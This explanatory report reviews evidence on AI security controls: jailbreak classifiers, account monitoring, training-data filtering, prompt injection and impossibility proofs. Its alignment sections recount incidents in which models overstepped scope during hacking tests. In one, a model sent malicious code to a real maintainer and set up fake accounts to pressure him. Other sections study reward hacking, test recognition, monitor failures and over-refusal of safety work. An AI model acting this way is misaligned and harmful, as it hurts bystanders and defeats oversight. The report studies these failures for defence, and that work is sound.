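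New tools can also reduce the time needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Watching accounts and restricting access

A developer that runs its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns across their messages and close suspicious accounts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI uses access controls and monitoring, among other measures, to guard against hacking. The company also planned to give qualifying customers who work on cyber defence access to stronger capabilities.

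There is much less public evidence on account monitoring than on classifiers, but there is good reason to expect monitoring to help. Anthropic wanted its bounty hunters to keep trying, and they made about 198,000 attempts for each serious flaw they found in the final classifier. A customer who set off the classifier hundreds of times would give the developer many chances to close the account. Monitoring would do less against an attacker who already had a working jailbreak and needed it only once.

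Restricting a model to vetted customers works only while others can't get the same abilities elsewhere. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Keeping a strong hacking model from the public therefore only delays attackers, but the delay may give defenders a useful half a year or so to fix the flaws the model can find.

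People may also be able to rebuild a restricted tool. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could reproduce three AI tools for biology from short descriptions, given the resources to train them. The agents came close to matching one tool, matched or beat the published results of another, and had no clear success with the third. Giving them the full paper instead of only the abstract helped modestly with one tool and made no consistent difference to the others.

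Withholding the code for such tools therefore protects less than it seems to. But the agents didn't have to find their own training data, so withholding dangerous data might work better. *ReproBAIT* calls for more research on that.

### What remains in an open-weight model

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, notes that once copies of an open-weight model have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards than with a hosted service. Only the controls built into the weights remain, which in practice means refusal training and data filtering.

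British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated company network to attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. But the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, so Kimi K3 could be more useful to an ordinary criminal despite being weaker.

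Data filtering is meant to avoid this problem by preventing the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), some on ordinary text and some on text without dangerous biology. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document that has fewer than two.
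2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges dangerous.

A stricter version skips the second stage and removes everything the first stage catches, about 8% of the documents. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge, but no better than guessing on one form of the dangerous-biology test. The test measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, so a model could do well on it without being able to help anyone build one. At first, a model could also score 46% on the four-choice questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

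Researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that ten thousand steps take about ten hours on one powerful chip and cost roughly $50. An attacker would also need suitable text and some skill in machine learning, which may be bigger obstacles than the money.

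Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it never learned in training. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, and an AI agent that can search the web might find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could look up such easily found information without the model, so the model adds little. This is less convincing for an agent that can combine fifty papers in an afternoon. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

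Anthropic has had mixed results with filtering training data. In 2025, UK AISI cited work by the company in which filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones. One of Anthropic's safeguards researchers later explained why the company hadn't relied on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. The researcher said that removing only the most specific material had little effect, and that removing enough to make a difference would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists. The researcher gave no figures, so it is hard to tell whether a better filter would have changed the result.

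### Hacking and protein models

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at hacking as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

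Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. Each had three attempts per task to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released, filtered model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%.

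Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. Filtering reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The comparison is good because Moonshot tested similar models with and without the control, which developers rarely do in public. But the effect was small, probably because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

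Moonshot justifies releasing the weights by saying that it doesn't want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This justification has the same problem as the thresholds that compare a new model with its rivals.

Filtering could matter more for specialised biology models, because their developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering clearly worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins but didn't change predictions about other proteins. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging.

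The loss of ability was also uneven, with most of it coming from one family of viruses and almost none from some others. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and cost no more than about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that people could recover filtered knowledge from open biology models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice filtering slows down or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

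### Has anyone come to less harm?

All of these studies measure what happens in tests. To find out how much harm a control prevents, researchers would need data on real users, comparable to the insurance claims that Woods and Seymour used to rank security controls. Anthropic's month-long trial did use real conversations, but its result of 0.05% is only the rate at which the classifier would have refused requests, including harmless ones.

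Developers' reports on misuse come closer to showing whether the controls work. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish accounts of scams, propaganda and hacking they have found on their services, and usually say they banned the people responsible. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, which may well have prevented further break-ins, but its controls hadn't prevented the first ones.

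These reports can include only misuse a developer notices. As with the State Department's rising number of attacks, an increase in bans could mean more misuse or better monitoring. The numbers also don't show what happened after a ban. A banned scammer may have switched to an open-weight model and cheated just as many people.

A developer could learn more by introducing a new safeguard for some customers a few months before others, then comparing how much misuse investigators find in each group. That might work for common crimes such as fraud, though the worst kinds of misuse are probably too rare to measure this way.

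## What evidence is there that alignment controls work?

Alignment controls deal with the model's own conduct, whereas misuse controls have to stop people who want to do harm. A developer therefore needs alignment controls even if every user is honest. Experiments show that some alignment controls change what models do. The most practical results concern simple organisational measures, such as making one AI agent responsible for the safety of a whole team's work. Results on training and testing are harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

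Developers have five main kinds of measure. The table shows how each might deal with a model that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the program:

| Measure | How it might deal with the deleted tests |
|---|---|
| Training on a written specification | The developer rewards the model for following a document that tells it to report failures |
| Behavioural tests before release | Testers give the model programs it can't fix and count how often it deletes the tests |
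| Inspection of internal activity | Researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises the deletion as cheating |
| Monitoring | A separate program watches the agent's commands and blocks the deletion |
| Rules for teams of agents | One agent has the job of checking the finished program |

### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. The institute deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

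In the worst run, the AI being tested sent malicious code to a real open-source project whose maintainer, the person who approves changes, was not involved in the test. It set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm.

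The set-up probably made things worse. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution. The institute also said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to deceive people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation to find out why the model attacked. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

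With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models they tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A test that only asked models what they should do would have missed these attacks.

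Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments only in support of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whichever model made them.

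### How long does an instruction last?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

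Anthropic replayed parts of this incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns (rounds of reasoning and action) since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder worked, but its effect faded quickly, which is a serious weakness in a task that runs to nearly 2,000 actions.

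Different models also responded to different information. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In replays, it acted against the company's website about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack.

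Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause in training, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning on a test that the training hadn't included. This is some evidence that alignment training helps, though an improvement on one test may not carry over to a 30-hour hacking task.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer wants, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that learned either one would behave the same way.

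Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Working at Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, and at OpenAI, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and changed what the models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed.
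2. They trained one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second.
3. They gave both copies a task that forced them to choose between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

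These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't show how the public model behaves. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version more honest, possibly because they mentioned honesty so often. But the method passed a check in which the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

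A model that optimises for its grader's approval may also do well on alignment tests, which is a problem for alignment controls. Training it to stop misbehaving might teach it only what the grader approves of in that situation. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier 2025 study, by a team that included several of the same researchers, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

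### When a model recognises the test

To find out how common attacks on outsiders are, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, and they read its written reasoning to see why it held back in other runs:

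| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

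Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often with better tools.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged a possible alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the tasks it treats as real work and never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises 5% of tests, it will attack in 57% of all tests. If a later version recognises 95%, it will attack in only 3%, although it is just as dangerous in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the Anthropic models' improvement came from recognising tests.

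A model that correctly concludes that the people and servers in a test are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt, which can make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, so its score of 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. However, the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real.

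Researchers have several ways of separating good conduct from good recognition, but none is reliable enough to correct a test score.

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. This misses anything the model doesn't write down. Asking the model directly can reveal more. When asked, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45% of its answers. But the question may have given the model the idea, and small changes in wording affect the answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

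Researchers can also change the evidence and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the Python incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly stated this at only 1% of steps. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the evidence differently in the middle of the task. Replays of this kind also have a weakness, because they usually start partway through an attack and the model may just be continuing the behaviour already in its history.

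Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. One of Anthropic's tools translates this activity into a paragraph of English. Its output gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less confident than it claimed that its surroundings were simulated. But the output can include invented details, and Anthropic says it has more confidence in the model's written reasoning and answers. That caution is sensible, but it means researchers still rely mostly on what the model writes.

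When a prompt stated the grader's preference openly, some models recognised a trap and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by teaching models about the grader in training instead of mentioning it in the test. But their method needs access to the model's training and thousands of documents for each belief, so an outside tester can't easily use it on a finished product.

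### What would monitors have caught?

Monitoring a model while it works avoids part of this problem, because it covers real tasks. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its four incidents. The classifiers that guard its public Fable 5 model against hacking would have blocked all three, and the ones that block dangerous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two.

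A third kind of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated and report no harm. Anthropic already knew about the incident when it ran these checks, so they don't show how many unknown incidents the monitors would catch.

Developers often combine imperfect measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques fail independently. Two measures that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated, but will still miss 10% if they fail on the same incidents. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning is an example of a shared failure, since the same bad argument that let the attack continue also got it past the monitor.

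### Putting one agent in charge

Developers increasingly have several agents work on a task together, and a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

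The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program with no false alarms would have to treat 27 patients to meet the safety target, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between them.

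Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and often nobody tested the whole program on real data. Agents that noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap disappeared. They relied on another AI model to identify these behaviours in the transcripts.

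They then tried different ways of organising the team:

| Change to the team | Average increase in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points, but possibly due to chance |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points |
| For comparison: a single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

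The safety lead could change any part of the program, no matter who had written it. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining the document with a safety lead also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, so a team's results on one task are a poor predictor of its results on another.

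All the models came from Anthropic. The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught more sepsis had to spend more on treatment. The safety lead changed the team's priorities, which a hospital may want but another customer might not.

### Cheating spreads even when a reviewer catches it

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a possible reason why review isn't enough. It describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

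In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) cheated too. One remedy would be to keep rejected work out of the record.

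Warnings from honest teammates helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One message naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbours' work. After one planted agent began to cheat, the share of cheaters rose to 30% within a few rounds, or to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the cheating didn't always last.

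Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat would be accepted, it reported the faulty test. This is an excellent result, but it can't show whether the model would behave the same way in a task that looked less like a test.

### Which measures have a pass mark?

Several of these measures closely resemble ordinary security controls. Isolating an agent from the internet is network security, and Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Monitoring is also an old security practice. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that a lack of it was the common failure in the recent incidents at several organisations.

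Naming a safety lead resembles the US government's rule that a named official must accept the risk before a system can operate. Anthropic has also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of a new model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. It therefore recommends relying more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. An auditor could check for these practices without deciding whether the company's model is aligned.

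Behavioural tests have no such simple check. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes them as "still nascent" and says it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. Even a good result is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do some of the work, which a company might reasonably count as a failure too.

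Similar tests can also give very different scores. In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. In Anthropic's own simulation of the incidents, the same models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Neither figure is wrong, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different things. But if the limit were 5%, both models would pass the first test and fail the second.

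A stricter limit would require a great many test runs. If a regulator approved only models that made no attacks in 300 runs, a model that attacks in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing. If customers then gave that model a million similar tasks, it would attack about 10,000 times.

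## Does the generality of AI models prevent agreement on controls?

It is hard to set a pass mark for a model partly because nobody can list everything people will do with it. No rule built into a model can make it safe for every use, so generality does rule out agreement on that kind of control. But general-purpose computers raised the same problem, and security specialists still agreed on controls, mostly by applying them to organisations and particular uses. The comparison fits a chatbot in an office well, but it is weaker for AI agents that choose their own methods and for models that gain new abilities with each release.

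### Why a rule for the model isn't enough

The argument against agreement has four steps:

1. A control needs a rule about what to allow. A firewall can block unwanted traffic only after someone has decided which traffic the company wants.
2. A general model has no fixed list of tasks, so its developer can't write down everything to allow.
3. The developer could list what to forbid instead, but the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. An explanation of how a piece of ransomware spreads is useful to a criminal and to a hospital's IT staff.
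4. No rule for the model alone can therefore separate safe uses from unsafe ones.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a user might ask for an email telling a colleague that a deadline has moved and the details are in the attached file. If the email is used for phishing, the harm is in the attachment, which the model does not have access to. The model could therefore avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary work emails too. Someone spreading disinformation could likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

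Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model should always refuse to generate it. They first included sexual images of people who hadn't consented, but removed them after a reader's comment, because a model can't tell who has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, since users lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails. This weakens the fourth step, because a rule that blocks some harmless requests can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

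Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some use in training models to refuse, but they think most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

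### Why most alarms would be false

A developer can still use an imperfect rule, but even a fairly accurate one does badly when nearly every request is harmless. Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
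| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. Reviewing each one for two minutes to find the 95 harmful requests would take about 336 hours. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, it would block 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. A program that only books dental appointments avoids this problem by rejecting everything else, but a general model has to let almost everything through.

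Real filters can do much worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters from several large companies and finds none that does well at both blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. The best-balanced filter missed 18% of harmful prompts and blocked 9% of harmless ones. At those rates, the service would get 82 correct alarms and about 90,000 false ones, though everyday requests may be easier to judge than test prompts.

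A second filter makes the alarms much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the one in the table and checks only the 10,094 flagged requests, it will flag about 90 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the service misses about 10 harmful requests instead of 5. These figures assume that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which would not be true if, for example, both flagged a biology student's homework because it contained the word "virus".

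Narrowing the subject a classifier covers also helps reduce false alarms. Anthropic's final classifier, which covers only weapons of mass destruction, refused 0.05% of real traffic. In a million requests, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.05% of the harmless ones and caught 95 harmful ones would raise about 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an account is easier to judge than a single request, because an account may have sent hundreds of requests. At the rates in the table, a harmless user who sends 200 requests will set off the filter about twice, while someone who sends 20 harmful ones will set it off about 19 times. A developer that investigated only accounts with ten or more alarms would bother few innocent people. The exceptions would be people such as security researchers, whose work resembles an attacker's and might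 set off the filter often.

### Prompt injection is hard to design away

Generality also lets outsiders misuse an AI system. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

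David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that security staff often mistake this for SQL injection, an older problem. In SQL injection, a website visitor types part of a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the visitor types as plain text.

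A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that markers and warnings don't create a hard boundary. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely. The weakness is closely tied to the models' ability to follow instructions in almost any wording, which is what makes them useful.

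Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue mathematically that training can't guarantee perfect protection against attacks on models that process trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way. Training can cover only a finite number of ways to word or encode an attack, and attackers can always find others. The proof doesn't show that any particular model will fail, and it doesn't apply to systems that keep instructions and untrusted text apart, for example by having a separate program decide which tools the model may use.

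David C recommends limits of this kind, which work even if the model is fooled. One simple rule is that while a model reads something from an outsider, it should have only the outsider's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's CV then couldn't open the salary file, because the stranger couldn't. This rule applies least privilege, AC-6 in NIST's catalog, to a new kind of user. It won't stop a fooled model from giving the candidate a high score. David C accepts that some systems can't tolerate the remaining risk and perhaps shouldn't use a language model.

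The security field has been slow to fix such problems before. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, before better defaults made them rare. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. They trace early warnings about overflows to the Air Force panel's 1972 report. Mature defences took about three decades by their estimate, and no single fix was enough.

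### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Other researchers have proved that particular safeguards can't be perfect. Their proofs support the claim that nobody can guarantee a general model's safety, but each relies on assumptions that a developer may be able to avoid.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training shrinks the bad part but may not remove it. An attacker can then write sentences that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part, and the model will continue in the same manner. A prompt with this many sentences is enough:

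prompt length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Here α is the initial weight of the bad part, ε is how far the model's behaviour may be from the bad part's, and β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad part. If α is one in a million, ε is 0.01 and each sentence multiplies the bad part's odds by 100, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If better training makes the initial weight a million times smaller, the attacker needs only eight sentences.

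In a test on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, a few sentences did change the model's behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts stay clearly distinguishable and that the model's weights don't change. Their proof doesn't cover behaviour that the developer has removed completely, which is the aim of data filtering. It also doesn't cover the use of a separate classifier to block the answer.

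*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that are separate from the AI model. An attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A second proof covers filters that read the model's answers, including some with more computing power than the model.

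Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a system safe by adding external filters. But their proofs rely on specially constructed models, whose behaviour they concede may be contrived. They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, whereas the first check in Anthropic's newer classifiers examines them. Still, they warn that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn up in practice. In 2016 an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

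In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any possible text, an error-free filter exists only if a computer could always decide whether a text breaks the filter's rule. A computer can always check a text for banned phrases. It can't always enforce a ban on writing programs that would ever do something harmful, because no program can work out in advance what every other program will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that run programs. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't make every answer safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe ones unchanged.

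Security has had its own result of this kind since the 1980s. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that ran the detector on itself and infected other files only if the detector classified the program as clean. Either answer would then be wrong. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation. Yet six years later, the British code of practice made virus protection one of its key controls.

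Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), explains why that was reasonable. The proof shows that every detector gets some programs wrong, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Amer and colleagues likewise stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. They suggest that rules should state the tolerable error rate for a particular use and kind of attacker.

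Naming the attacker matters because an average can fail to reflect most of the damage. The filter in the table misses five harmful requests. If each miss costs $1 million, the loss is $5 million. If attackers learn to get half of their requests through, the loss rises to $50 million, although the filter still classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

### Computers are general-purpose too

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison suggests that certifying models will be hard, but that agreeing on controls is more achievable. A company can require two people to approve large payments, which works whether or not a fraudster uses AI. Security catalogs don't require the company's laptops to be incapable of fraud. Agreement on such controls survived even though broad product evaluation failed. The US branch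 of the Common Criteria gave up that kind of evaluation for operating systems in 2014.

NIST is writing its AI overlays for particular uses. It expects organisations to manage the risks with methods similar to those for any other software. Once an organisation has chosen a use, it can specify what the model may do. For example, an employer can give a model that screens job applications a short list of tasks and forbid everything else.

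*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of work "downstream" safety. For example, engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the general model, including whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Overlays for particular uses help much less with upstream safety, because a developer that sells a chatbot to the public doesn't know what each customer will do with it.

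### Agents and new releases

An AI agent works out many of its own steps, while an ordinary computer follows programs that people have written. The person who sets an agent's task may therefore not know which controls it will need. UK AISI, for example, didn't expect Mythos 5 to send malicious code to a real software project.

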